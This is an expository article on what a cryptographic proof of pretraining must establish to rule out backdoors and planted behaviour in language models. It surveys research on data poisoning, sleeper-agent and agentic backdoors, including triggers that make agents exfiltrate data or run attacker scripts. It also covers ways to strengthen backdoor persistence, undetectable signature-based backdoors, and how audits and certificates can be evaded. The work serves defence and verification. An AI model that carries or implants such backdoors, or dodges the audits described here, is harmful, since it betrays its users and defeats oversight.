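# What a proof about pretraining must establish to exclude planted behaviour

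## What pretraining, planted behaviour and a proof of training are

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by running it on example text and adjusting the weights so that its predictions improve. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, most of it collected from the web. A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that running a stated training program on a particular body of data produced a particular set of weights. Cryptographers designed such proofs for cases where a customer or regulator wants to know how a developer made a model, but the developer wants to keep the weights and data secret. Planted behaviour is hidden behaviour that somebody put into the model on purpose, and whether a proof of training can exclude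 it depends on what the proof covers.

### How pretraining works

Pretraining starts from random weights, which the training program draws from a random number generator initialized with a short value called the training seed. The program also cuts the corpus into tokens (words or pieces of words) and shuffles the text. It then trains the model in a loop. At each step, the program takes the next batch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next at each position. The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For each position, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1/4 on that token gives a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, while a probability of 9/10 gives about 0.11. From the loss, the program computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The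 optimizer then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

In slightly simplified form, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write one turn of the loop as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Opt}(\theta_t, \nabla L(\theta_t; x_t), \eta_t, s_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $x_t$ for the batch, $\eta_t$ for the learning rate (how far the weights move) and $s_t$ for what the optimizer keeps from earlier steps. The weights $\theta_T$ after the last step, $T$, are the base model. A run over 100 billion tokens in batches of a million takes 100,000 steps. Each step starts from the weights the previous one left, so a change to one early batch can affect every later step.

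A base model continues text, which makes it awkward to use as an assistant, so developers follow pretraining with post-training. Supervised fine-tuning runs the same training loop on a much smaller set of good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for completing tasks.

### Planted behaviour and backdoors

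Planted behaviour is behaviour that someone deliberately caused by choosing some input to training. It is a backdoor if it appears only when the model's input contains a secret trigger. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that gives even-handed advice about software, except that it recommends the company's own products whenever the phrase "copper lantern" appears in the conversation. A reviewer who does not know the phrase sees only the even-handed advice. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoored model as two policies in one set of weights, a malicious one when the trigger is in the input and the normal one otherwise.

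The word "deliberately" matters in this definition. A chatbot might also favour its maker because the web holds many flattering pages about the maker, in which case nobody planted the behaviour. The two cases could produce identical outputs and differ only in the history of the weights. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, but that observation alone does not show whether anybody intended it.

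Some planted behaviour has no trigger. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models to prefer one brand of printer or to get the relative size of Texas and California wrong, for every user who asked. Other planted behaviour has a trigger broader than any fixed phrase. The research group Forethought, in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed orientation towards one actor's interests that someone "intentionally caused". The group notes that the condition for it can range from a narrow trigger to the model's continuous reading of the context.

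Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small examples. Their models encouraged users towards extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only if the user already showed extreme views that would help that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 2.5% of near misses where those views were absent. Auditors using five standard ways of questioning the models found nothing unless they already knew which politician to ask about.

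Those who plant behaviour differ in what they control. A developer that does it as company policy controls the text, the seed, the code and the records of the run. An insider, such as an engineer who maintains the data pipeline, controls only some of these and must also deceive colleagues. Outsiders control only the text they can get into the corpus, but that can be enough to plant behaviour. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia by editing it just before the snapshots used in training sets are taken. According to *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, backdoored DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by leaving text in public code repositories on which the model later trained. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026)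 also counts a misaligned AI system as a possible attacker.

In a proof of training, the developer is the prover, and a dishonest one will look for a false record that passes. An honest developer that unknowingly trained on a poisoned web page can still produce a valid proof.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data. Suppose Ana wants to predict an election without influencing anyone. She writes down a name and a long random number, runs both through a hash function and publishes the result. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and is built so that nobody can find two inputs with the same output. After the vote, Ana reveals the name and the number, and anybody can redo the calculation to check them. Without the random number, a reader could hash each candidate's name and see which one matches. *zkLoRA*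 (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms for the two properties of a commitment. It is binding because Ana cannot change her prediction after publishing the hash, and hiding because nobody can read the prediction before she reveals it.

A training corpus is a long list of documents, and its developer may want to reveal one without revealing the rest. A Merkle root is a commitment that allows this. With four documents, the developer hashes each one, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, then hashes those two values into a single root, which it publishes. To show that document 3 belongs to the list, the developer reveals document 3, the hash of document 4 and the combined hash of documents 1 and 2, which are enough to recompute the root. Doubling the list adds only one more hash to the check, so a list of a billion documents needs about 30.

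A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In the usual classroom example, Ana has to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls are different colours. One is red and the other is green, but Ben suspects that they are the same. He puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, and brings them out. Ana then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would be right half the time. After she has been right 20 times in a row, Ben has good reason to accept that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

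The chance that a false claim survives such a test is the soundness error. For 20 rounds with the balls, it is 1 in 1,048,576. In proofs about computations, the soundness error usually comes from algebra. Liao and colleagues explain that the prover's claim about a sum becomes a claim about polynomials, which the verifier checks at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points, so if the verifier picks from $|F|$ possible numbers, a false equality passes with probability at most $d/|F|$. With $d = 3$ and 101 numbers, this bound is about 3%. Working systems pick from so many numbers that the error is negligible, although many give this assurance only against a cheating prover with realistic computing power.

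Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, put these pieces together into a definition of a proof of training. The public sees two commitments, $C_M$ for the model and $C_D$ for the dataset. The prover shows that it knows a model $M$ and a dataset $D$ such that $C_M$ is a commitment to $M$, $C_D$ is a commitment to $D$, and

$$M = \mathrm{Train}(D)$$

Their system covers XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees, but the same relation applies to a language model if Train is the pretraining loop with its seed and settings specified.

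None of these conditions restricts what $D$ may contain. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, makes a similar point with a weather report of rain in New York. Cryptography can guarantee that a program fetched the report from a particular website and processed it correctly, but not that the report is true.

In practice, people also use the term "proof of training" more loosely than this definition. In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to finished weights, an auditor then picks test sequences, and the developer proves what loss the weights reach on them. Such a proof is an outcome certificate. Liang and colleagues state that it does not cover the gradient steps, which is why it needs less computation. A backdoored model can pass as long as the auditor's sequences do not contain the trigger.

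### Why a proof of fine-tuning leaves the base model open

Many developers do not pretrain their own models. The coding company Cursor, for instance, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from another laboratory. Such a developer could use a system like zkLoRA to prove its own fine-tuning and take the base model as given. The proof would be valid even if the base model already had a backdoor. How much this matters depends on whether clean training removes an existing backdoor.

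Hubinger and colleagues drew wide attention to the question with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They gave models backdoors, including one that made a model write vulnerable code, and found that the behaviour persisted after safety training by reinforcement learning. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, can backfire. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes cases where it hid the behaviour by teaching models to recognise their triggers better. But as Zhang and colleagues pointed out, the *Sleeper Agents* team planted its backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

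Boisvert and colleagues tested what happens when a developer downloads a compromised model and adapts it. Their agents (models that act by calling tools or clicking through websites) handled simulated customer requests in the τ-Bench benchmark and navigated websites in the WebArena benchmark. They first planted a backdoor by fine-tuning, with a poison rate of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena. The τ-Bench trigger was a dull notice about privacy regulations inside some customer data, and an agent that read it sent the customer's details to an outside server.

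The team then fine-tuned the compromised models again on clean data only. For τ-Bench, it prepared sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. Each set contained the same 70 examples from the airline domain used in the test, plus general tool-calling examples. For WebArena, it reused the data source it had poisoned earlier but removed the malicious samples, which should be close to the best case for the defender. Attack success, the share of tasks in which the agent carried out the malicious action, stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena. Performance on the ordinary tasks improved at first, so a developer who watched only that measure would have thought the training was going well.

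The clean training on τ-Bench was fairly light. Its learning rate was a tenth of the one used to plant the backdoor, and with a batch size of 32 and two passes over the data, even the 5K tier had only about 310 updates. The WebArena runs used ordinary learning rates, so light training explains that result less easily. In both cases, though, the clean training started from a model that the team had poisoned after instruction tuning. The experiment therefore shows what a malicious supplier can do, but it is weaker evidence about poison that enters during pretraining.

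Longer clean training can weaken a backdoor much more. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, gave coding agents a backdoor that uploaded a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. They tracked the backdoor through 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning and then 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning removed most of it, and reinforcement learning left the rest about the same.

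The team then asked why some backdoors last longer. If $L_b$ is the loss on the backdoor behaviour (low when the backdoor is strong), one clean update changes it roughly like this:

$$L_b(\theta') \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta \, G_b \cdot G_c$$

$G_b$ and $G_c$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Clean training weakens the backdoor if these gradients point in broadly opposite directions and reinforces it if they point in broadly the same direction. An attacker can therefore prepare a model before release so that its backdoor starts out stronger and its gradients align better with ordinary training. Zhan and colleagues did this without access to the developer's data.

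| Attack success | 3B model | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor, before clean training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | 7% | 20% | 8% |
| Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | 21% | 74% | 37% |
| Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning | 22% | 76% | 36% |

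Inserting the backdoor cut the number of benchmark tasks the 30B model solved from 101 of 300 to 20, a drop that a careful buyer would probably notice.

Other experiments also favour the defender. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 50 to 100 alignment examples greatly weakened a backdoor they had fine-tuned into GPT-3.5-turbo. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO completely deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Clean post-training therefore often helps, but it is hard to rely on because the outcome varies with the backdoor and the recipe, and the attacker chooses the backdoor.

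All of these backdoors were added after pretraining. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on it from scratch. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after clean fine-tuning and DPO. The fourth, which was meant to disable safety training, did not persist.

The most direct evidence comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), by Hu, Hu and colleagues. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison, and turned each one into a command-line agent through clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The more effective version of the poison was ordinary prose. A document might read like a note about a routine infrastructure fix and mention in passing that a certain file path calls for a certain command. The trigger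 was any file path containing "anthropic", and the command downloaded and ran a script from the attacker's server.

At the end of the pipeline, the 4B agent issued the command on 92.7% of triggered prompts, where a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. This measure favours the attacker, but a deployed agent does meet similar inputs many times. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the success rate was 10.5%. Success rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6B to 51.9% at 1.7B for the file-path trigger. These models are very small by current standards, so it is unknown whether the trend continues to frontier scale.

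Unlike the 30B coding model, these agents showed no loss of ability. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one, and the poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of harmless command-line requests. Testing the base model for the backdoor would not have helped much, because attack success was low straight after pretraining. The model had not yet learned the chat format the agent uses, and attack success rose during the clean fine-tuning. Even if Hu and colleagues had honestly proved every step of their post-training, the agent would still have run the attacker's script.

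## What exactly would have to be proved

A proof of training usually establishes how a developer got from some inputs to some weights. To exclude planted behaviour, it would also have to cover the inputs. If Hu and colleagues had also proved their agent's pretraining, the proof would have correctly shown that the weights came from the pretraining corpus, but 0.1% of that corpus was poisoned, so the agent would still have run the attacker's script.

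### The usual statement

In the relation $M = \mathrm{Train}(D)$, the random numbers are part of Train. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) treats them as a separate input, which the developer commits to along with the data. It gives a proof of this form for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) proves the same kind of statement for larger models.

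A frontier developer may want to hide the training program too, since the program contains trade secrets. The statement then becomes

$$\exists\, D, r, P:\quad \theta = P(D, r),\quad C_\theta = \mathrm{Com}(\theta),\quad C_D = \mathrm{Com}(D),\quad C_r = \mathrm{Com}(r),\quad C_P = \mathrm{Com}(P)$$

The prover shows that it knows a dataset $D$, a training seed $r$ and a program $P$ such that running $P$ on $D$ with $r$ gives the weights $\theta$, and all four match their published commitments. Showing only that $D$, $r$ and $P$ exist would mean very little, because a hash function maps infinitely many files to each short output, so some file matching a published hash almost always exists.

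A developer can easily know the three inputs if it made them up. It could choose a $P$ that ignores the data and writes out a fixed list of numbers, which would make the statement true of any weights. If everyone can read $P$ and sees that it is ordinary pretraining, the developer can still put poisoned data into $D$. If somebody else supplies $D$, the developer can still pick $r$. In each case it can run the computation honestly and produce a valid proof without exploiting any flaw in the cryptography.

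Garg and colleagues formally define cheating as getting the verifier to accept a model other than the one the algorithm produces from the committed data and randomness. Under this definition, a prover who commits to poisoned data and submits the backdoored model it produces has not cheated. Garg and colleagues assume that the trainer generates the commitment to data and randomness honestly, but they note that the verifier could generate the randomness itself to stop the trainer from choosing it maliciously.

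The assumption suits some of the intended uses. For example, a company accused of stealing its model only needs to show that it trained the model itself. But for planted behaviour, most of what needs to be proved is already assumed.

### Five premises

A claim strong enough to exclude planted behaviour has to take the free choice of inputs away from the prover. It can be built from five premises:

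1. The developer fixed $D$ before anyone knew $r$, and $D$ contains nothing planted.
2. The developer fixed $P$ before anyone knew $r$, and $P$ contains nothing planted.
3. Nobody could choose or predict $r$.
4. The initial weights $\theta_0$ follow from $P$ and $r$, and for every step $t$ from 1 to $T$, $\theta_t = \mathrm{Step}_P(\theta_{t-1}, B_t, r)$, where $B_t$ is the batch that $P$ selects from $D$ using $r$.
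5. The weights that people use are $\theta_T$.

If all five premises hold, the released weights are a fixed function of $D$, $P$ and $r$, and nobody used any of these to cause hidden behaviour. This is what it means for a model to have no planted behaviour from pretraining. If the proof omits any one of the premises, it leaves open a way to plant behaviour.

If the developer does not have to fix the training data $D$, it can train on one corpus and show auditors another. Even if it fixes $D$, it can commit to a poisoned corpus and train on it honestly unless someone checks the content. The check has to cover the corpus as a whole, because a developer can also plant behaviour by leaving documents out. For example, a company could delete every unfavourable review of its own products from an ordinary web crawl, and an auditor could read each remaining document and find nothing wrong with it.

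The program covers everything that happens between the committed text and the finished weights, including the tokenizer, the loss and the rule for forming batches. Someone could write a loss that rewards the model for recommending the company's products after the phrase "copper lantern". More simply, the program could contain a list of poisoned documents and mix them into the batches. An auditor who examines only the committed dataset would miss these documents because they aren't in it.

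A developer that picks the seed can search for one with a useful effect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that for some simple networks, a developer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. The premise also has to rule out selection after training, where the developer trains ten models from ten randomly drawn seeds and releases the one that favours it most.

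One training step that departs from the declared computation can undo all the others. Suppose a developer computes the first 99,999 steps of a 100,000-step run as declared, then overwrites the weights with those of a backdoored model at the last step. 99.999% of the steps were computed as declared, but they had no effect on the final model.

Finally, a developer could prove a clean run and then release different weights, for instance after briefly fine-tuning the model on malicious examples. If the developer publishes the weights, anybody can recompute the commitment and compare it with the original, provided the developer also reveals the random number used to hide the weights in it. Customers who reach the model only through a website can't do this, so they would need a further proof that each answer came from the committed weights. Garg and colleagues mention such proofs of inference as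 a natural follow-up.

Even if all five premises hold, a model can behave badly. It may still pick up a bias towards its maker from sincere praise on the web, or imitate the deceptive machines of science fiction. It may also have adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has altered very slightly so that the model gets them wrong, which researchers find even in models that nobody has tampered with. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone can potentially exploit a natural adversarial example, whereas their backdoors work only for people who hold a secret key. The five premises exclude these backdoors but not natural adversarial examples. However, a page poisoned by an outsider makes the data premise false, even if the developer is honest and has never seen the page.

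### The error budget

Nobody can check the premises with certainty, so the claim comes with a probability of error. If a model has planted behaviour from pretraining, at least one premise must be false. For any strategy a cheating developer might follow, this gives

$$\Pr[\text{accept and planted}] \le \varepsilon_{\text{data}} + \varepsilon_{\text{prog}} + \varepsilon_{\text{seed}} + \varepsilon_{\text{steps}} + \varepsilon_{\text{release}} + \varepsilon_{\text{crypto}}$$

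The first five terms on the right are the probabilities that the auditor accepts although the premise in question is false. The last is the probability that the developer breaks a commitment or forges a proof. The inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound). It does not require the failures to be independent, which is useful because an attacker might well make them occur together.

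Suppose the cryptographic error is $2^{-100}$, the checks on the training steps fail with probability 1 in 100,000, and the people who examine the corpus miss a well-hidden poison one time in five. If the other terms are negligible, the total error is about 0.2. Reducing the cryptographic error to $2^{-200}$ would barely change that total.

The soundness error has a mathematical bound, but auditors have to estimate the miss rate of a content audit from trials with particular poisons. An attacker can use a poison the auditors have never tried, so a miss rate of one in five measured on last year's attacks may be much too low for this year's.

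The probability that an accepted model has a backdoor differs from the total because it also depends on how many developers cheat. Suppose 1,000 models go through the process, clean models always pass, and backdoored models pass one time in five. If 10 of the models have backdoors, about 2 of them pass along with 990 clean ones, so 0.2% of the accepted models have backdoors. If 500 have backdoors, about 100 of them pass along with 500 clean ones, and the share rises to 17%.

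The bound also covers only a single attempt. A developer with a 5% chance of planting behaviour undetected has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, so it matters that a rejected developer cannot retry in secret.

### A blueprint for a whole run

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) presents a design for proving pretraining at frontier scale. Its first aim was to enforce limits on computing power. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies extra rules to models trained with more than about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and regulators have to rely on the developer's own figure. But the design covers much more of a training run than the number of operations, so it is a good test of how far a proof could support the five premises.

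Before training starts, the developer publishes a single hash:

$$h = H\big(H(\text{spec}) \,\|\, \mathrm{root}(D) \,\|\, \mathrm{root}(\theta_0)\big)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, the bars mean that the values are joined end to end, and the two roots are Merkle roots of the dataset and the initial weights. The training specification, "spec", describes one complete training step, including the model's layers, the optimizer, the numerical precision, the rule for forming batches and the training seeds. It stays private. The auditor then picks random entries in the dataset, and the developer trains for one step on those entries and proves it did so correctly. This "genesis proof" ties the declaration to hardware that can carry it out.

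During training, the developer's chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. The developer publishes the hashes in a chain where each entry depends on the one before, so it can't later alter an entry without changing every entry after it. A developer working alone could still invent a consistent record of a computation that never took place, so the design also puts devices on the network between the machines to hash the traffic separately.

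The auditor commits to an audit seed before the run. When training ends, the auditor signs the last link of the chain and only then reveals the seed, which determines the steps and numbers to check. The developer reruns the chosen steps on chips at full speed, then proves that the results match the record. To do this, it runs a public checker inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. The checker tests selected entries of the results and does not repeat the training.

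All this depends on getting exactly the same numbers twice, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, $(1000 + 4) + 4$ gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, while $1000 + (4 + 4)$ gives 1010. Chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, so the specification has to fix the order. Many earlier systems avoided rounding by translating the model into whole-number arithmetic, but this meant they proved a slightly different calculation from the one the chips had done.

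Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues distinguish what they want to establish from what their current protocol checks. They want to establish a universal relation with seven conditions, U1 to U7, which must hold for the entire run.

| Condition | What must hold | What it contributes to the five premises |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | The commitments to the specification, data, initial weights and every later set of weights form one consistent, signed chain | Fixes the data and the program, whatever they contain |
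| U2 | A public procedure turns the specification into the program | Ties the program to the hidden specification |
| U3 | Batches and random choices follow from the committed data, the seed and the declared rules | Stops the developer from departing from its seed |
| U4 | The genesis step agrees with the program, the initial weights and the network record | Supports the correctness of the steps |
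| U5 | Every step produces the declared new weights and matching network traffic | Supports the correctness of the steps |
| U6 | Every committed operation has the right result, bit for bit | Supports the correctness of the steps |
| U7 | Each layer's output is the next layer's input | Supports the correctness of the steps |

A universal proof of these conditions would settle almost everything about the training steps, but less about the other premises. U1 fixes the corpus without restricting its contents. The blueprint optionally lets a developer prove that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the documents. This helps only if the classifier detects the poison, and Hu and colleagues' poison read like routine notes about infrastructure.

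Planting behaviour in the program is harder because the checker accepts only a fixed vocabulary of operations, such as matrix multiplication and attention. A developer could not add a line of code that looks for "copper lantern". However, the auditor sees only a hash of the specification, so they cannot judge whether the choices made within that vocabulary are harmless.

The seeds are also part of the private specification. U3 requires the developer to use the seed it committed to, but the developer may have chosen that seed deliberately. The initial weights are a larger gap. The developer commits to them, but none of the seven conditions requires them to be randomly generated, so a developer could start from weights that already contain a backdoor, train exactly as declared, and satisfy all seven. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this requirement to a later upgrade. The relation also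 ends with the final weights of the run and does not cover the weights that customers receive.

These gaps matter little for the blueprint's original purpose, since a poisoned document takes as much computing power as a clean one. They do matter for backdoors, and they show up in the error bound. For the protocol as it stands, which checks U5 to U7 only at the sampled places, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues derive a sum that can be written in condensed form as

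$$\varepsilon \le T\varepsilon_{\text{bind}} + \varepsilon_{\text{within}} + \varepsilon_{\text{miss}} + (1 + k)\,\varepsilon_{\text{proof}} + \varepsilon_{\text{reveal}} + \varepsilon_{\text{other}}$$

The first term is the chance that the developer opens a commitment to two different values, multiplied by the number of steps $T$ because every step adds a commitment. The second is the chance that the auditor checks a bad step but looks at the wrong numbers within it, and the third is the chance that the auditor checks no bad step. The next term covers the chance of a false proof at each of the $k$ checked steps and the genesis step. The last two terms cover a leaked or altered audit seed and failures of the remaining cryptographic tools. The largest term is $\varepsilon_{\text{miss}}$, which is about 4 in 100,000 if 1% of the steps are bad and the auditor checks 1,000.

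The terms in this sum cover only the training steps and the cryptography, so the sum does not include the chance that an auditor misses poisoned data in the corpus.

The blueprint is still a plan, and it covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2, which use only some of their weights for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that yields the gradients, for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. They rate this as the riskiest item in the plan because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

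### Certifying results instead

Proving a model's training history is laborious, which is a reason to prove something about the finished weights instead. Liang and colleagues report that the system of Abbaszadeh and colleagues needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image classifier. The work needed to produce Liang and colleagues' own outcome certificate does not depend on the number of training steps. For the parts of the calculation that they benchmarked, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

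The auditor in this scheme also sets the objective and an acceptable range for the score. The objective might be the ordinary loss or a measure of how well the model refuses harmful requests. The developer has to commit to the weights before it sees the test sequences, so it cannot fit the model to them.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed how badly certification can fail without such precautions. They attacked schemes that certify a model only on a fixed audit dataset. By engineering the training data, and without breaking the zero-knowledge proofs, they could certify that a model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data, although it was less than 30% accurate on fresh samples from the same distribution. They also defined stronger security requirements and described a general form of protocol that provably meets them.

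Testing on fresh samples would expose a model that performs badly on ordinary inputs, but a backdoored model usually performs well on them. If the trigger appears in one of every billion ordinary sequences and the auditor draws 10,000, the chance that any of them contains the trigger is about 1 in 100,000. Even if one did, the auditor might not notice, because the certificate gives only the average loss, and an extra loss of 5 on one sequence raises the average over 10,000 sequences by 0.0005.

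Another sort of outcome certificate concerns the training loss itself. In 2025, Tan and colleagues proposed proving that the finished weights lie near an optimum, for models whose loss is convex, or shaped like a single bowl. If the bowl curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction and its lowest point is $\theta^*$, then

$$\|\theta - \theta^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}{\mu}$$

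The gradient over the whole dataset, computed once at the end of training, therefore limits how far the weights can be from the optimum. If the gradient has length 0.001 and $\mu = 0.1$, the distance is at most 0.01. The prover can skip proving the training steps, and the choice of seed matters much less because every seed leads to the same optimum.

This is an advantage over the usual statement, at least for simple models. But $L$ is the loss on $D$, so if $D$ contains poison, the model that minimises $L$ may be backdoored. The certificate would then confirm that the developer had got close to that model. A language model's loss also has a vast number of minima, and pretraining normally stops before reaching any of them. Being near one would be weak evidence of which behaviour the model had learned.

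The most serious objection to certifying results comes from a backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, but the bank will test the model before using it.

A simple version of the backdoor uses a checksum. The company divides the numbers in an application into $n$ groups and notes whether each group contains an odd or an even number of non-negative values. If the results match a secret pattern, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. An input matches a randomly chosen pattern with probability $2^{-n}$, which for $n = 20$ is about one in a million. Anyone who knows the pattern can make an application match by changing the sign of at most $n$ numbers. But somebody who studies the model, or sees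 enough doctored applications, can work out the pattern.

Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with a digital signature. A signature scheme has two keys: a secret one that produces signatures, and a public one that anybody can use to check them. The application $x$ now has three parts: the main content $w$, one bit $y$ that encodes the answer the company wants, and some space $\sigma$ for a signature. If $h$ is the honest model, the backdoored one is

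$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two models differ only on inputs that carry a valid signature. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find such an input, and signature schemes are designed to make forgery infeasible. Therefore no efficient test that only queries the models can tell them apart. Seeing other people's signed applications does not help, because a signature on one application is not valid for another. Even a tester who has the weights cannot efficiently find an input on which the models differ, although they might notice the part of the model that checks signatures by inspecting the weights.

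The proof requires only the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It covers classifiers and models that output a single number, but the same kind of backdoor could in principle be built into a language model and triggered by signed text in the prompt. An auditor who asked for outcome certificates would then get the same scores for accuracy, fairness and refusals as from an honestly trained model, except with negligible probability.

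Ordinary pretraining is very unlikely to produce a signature checker by accident, so an attacker would probably build one by hand and insert it into the weights. A proof of the training steps would rule out doing this during training, because no declared gradient step would account for the change. The attacker would have to use something the proof doesn't cover, such as the choice of initial weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that all its gradients are zero and further gradient descent does not change it. Someone who could choose the initial weights might try to protect a signature checker this way while the rest of the model learned normally. The checker might not survive an optimizer that also shrinks every weight a little at each step, as many do.

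Goldwasser and colleagues thought that proofs of training could defend against their backdoors when a client only rents computing power. The client supplies the data, names a standard algorithm and makes sure that the random numbers are generated properly, and the provider proves that it followed the instructions. The researchers called the case where the provider also contributes machine learning expertise "considerably harder to handle", and left it for future work. Frontier developers are an extreme example of that case. They collect the documents and write the program themselves, with no client to specify either, so an auditor has to start from a corpus that the developer chose.

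## Committing to the training data

A developer that commits to its corpus before training, and then shows that the run used it, can't give auditors a cleaner one instead. Making the commitment is easy, but deciding what it should cover is harder, because the text that reaches a model differs a good deal from the documents the developer collected.

### From documents to a Merkle root

A developer usually prepares a corpus in four steps. It collects documents, most of them web pages. A cleaning program strips out menus and advertisements, drops pages that look like spam and removes duplicates. A tokenizer turns the remaining text into tokens, each represented by a whole number. A packing program joins the documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cuts the result into sequences of equal length, such as 4,096 tokens, so one sequence may contain parts of unrelated documents.

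The developer then hashes each sequence and combines the hashes in pairs until only the Merkle root is left. Suppose a toy corpus has eight documents, each filling one sequence. To keep the arithmetic readable, let hashes have two digits and let a pair $(a, b)$ combine into the last two digits of $3a + 7b$.

| Level of the tree | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Documents 1 to 8 | 44, 12, 90, 31, 63, 25, 79, 58 |
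| Pairs | 16, 87, 64, 43 |
| Groups of four | 57, 93 |
| Root | 22 |

The developer publishes the root, 22. Later, an auditor asks whether document 6 is in the corpus. The developer reveals the document and three hashes: 63 for document 5, 43 for documents 7 and 8, and 57 for documents 1 to 4. The auditor hashes document 6, gets 25, and works up the tree:

$$3 \cdot 63 + 7 \cdot 25 = 364 \to 64$$
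$$3 \cdot 64 + 7 \cdot 43 = 493 \to 93$$
$$3 \cdot 57 + 7 \cdot 93 = 822 \to 22$$

The result matches the published root. If the developer had changed a word in document 6 so that its hash became 26, the same steps would have given 71, 14 and 69. The check also confirms the document's position, because swapping documents 5 and 6 would change the 64 to 16. With two-digit hashes, a dishonest developer could find a substitute document with the same hash after about a hundred tries. Real hashes often have 256 bits, which makes the search infeasible.

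### What to commit to besides the text

A developer that commits only to the raw documents still controls how they are processed before training. A cleaning program that deletes the word "not" from certain pages would turn a warning against running a script into an instruction to run it. The developer could also train with one tokenizer and release another in which two brand names are swapped, so that everything the model learned about one brand comes out as a statement about the other. An auditor who reads the raw documents will find nothing wrong in either case. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) therefore argues that a definition of training data should include preprocessing and other side information.

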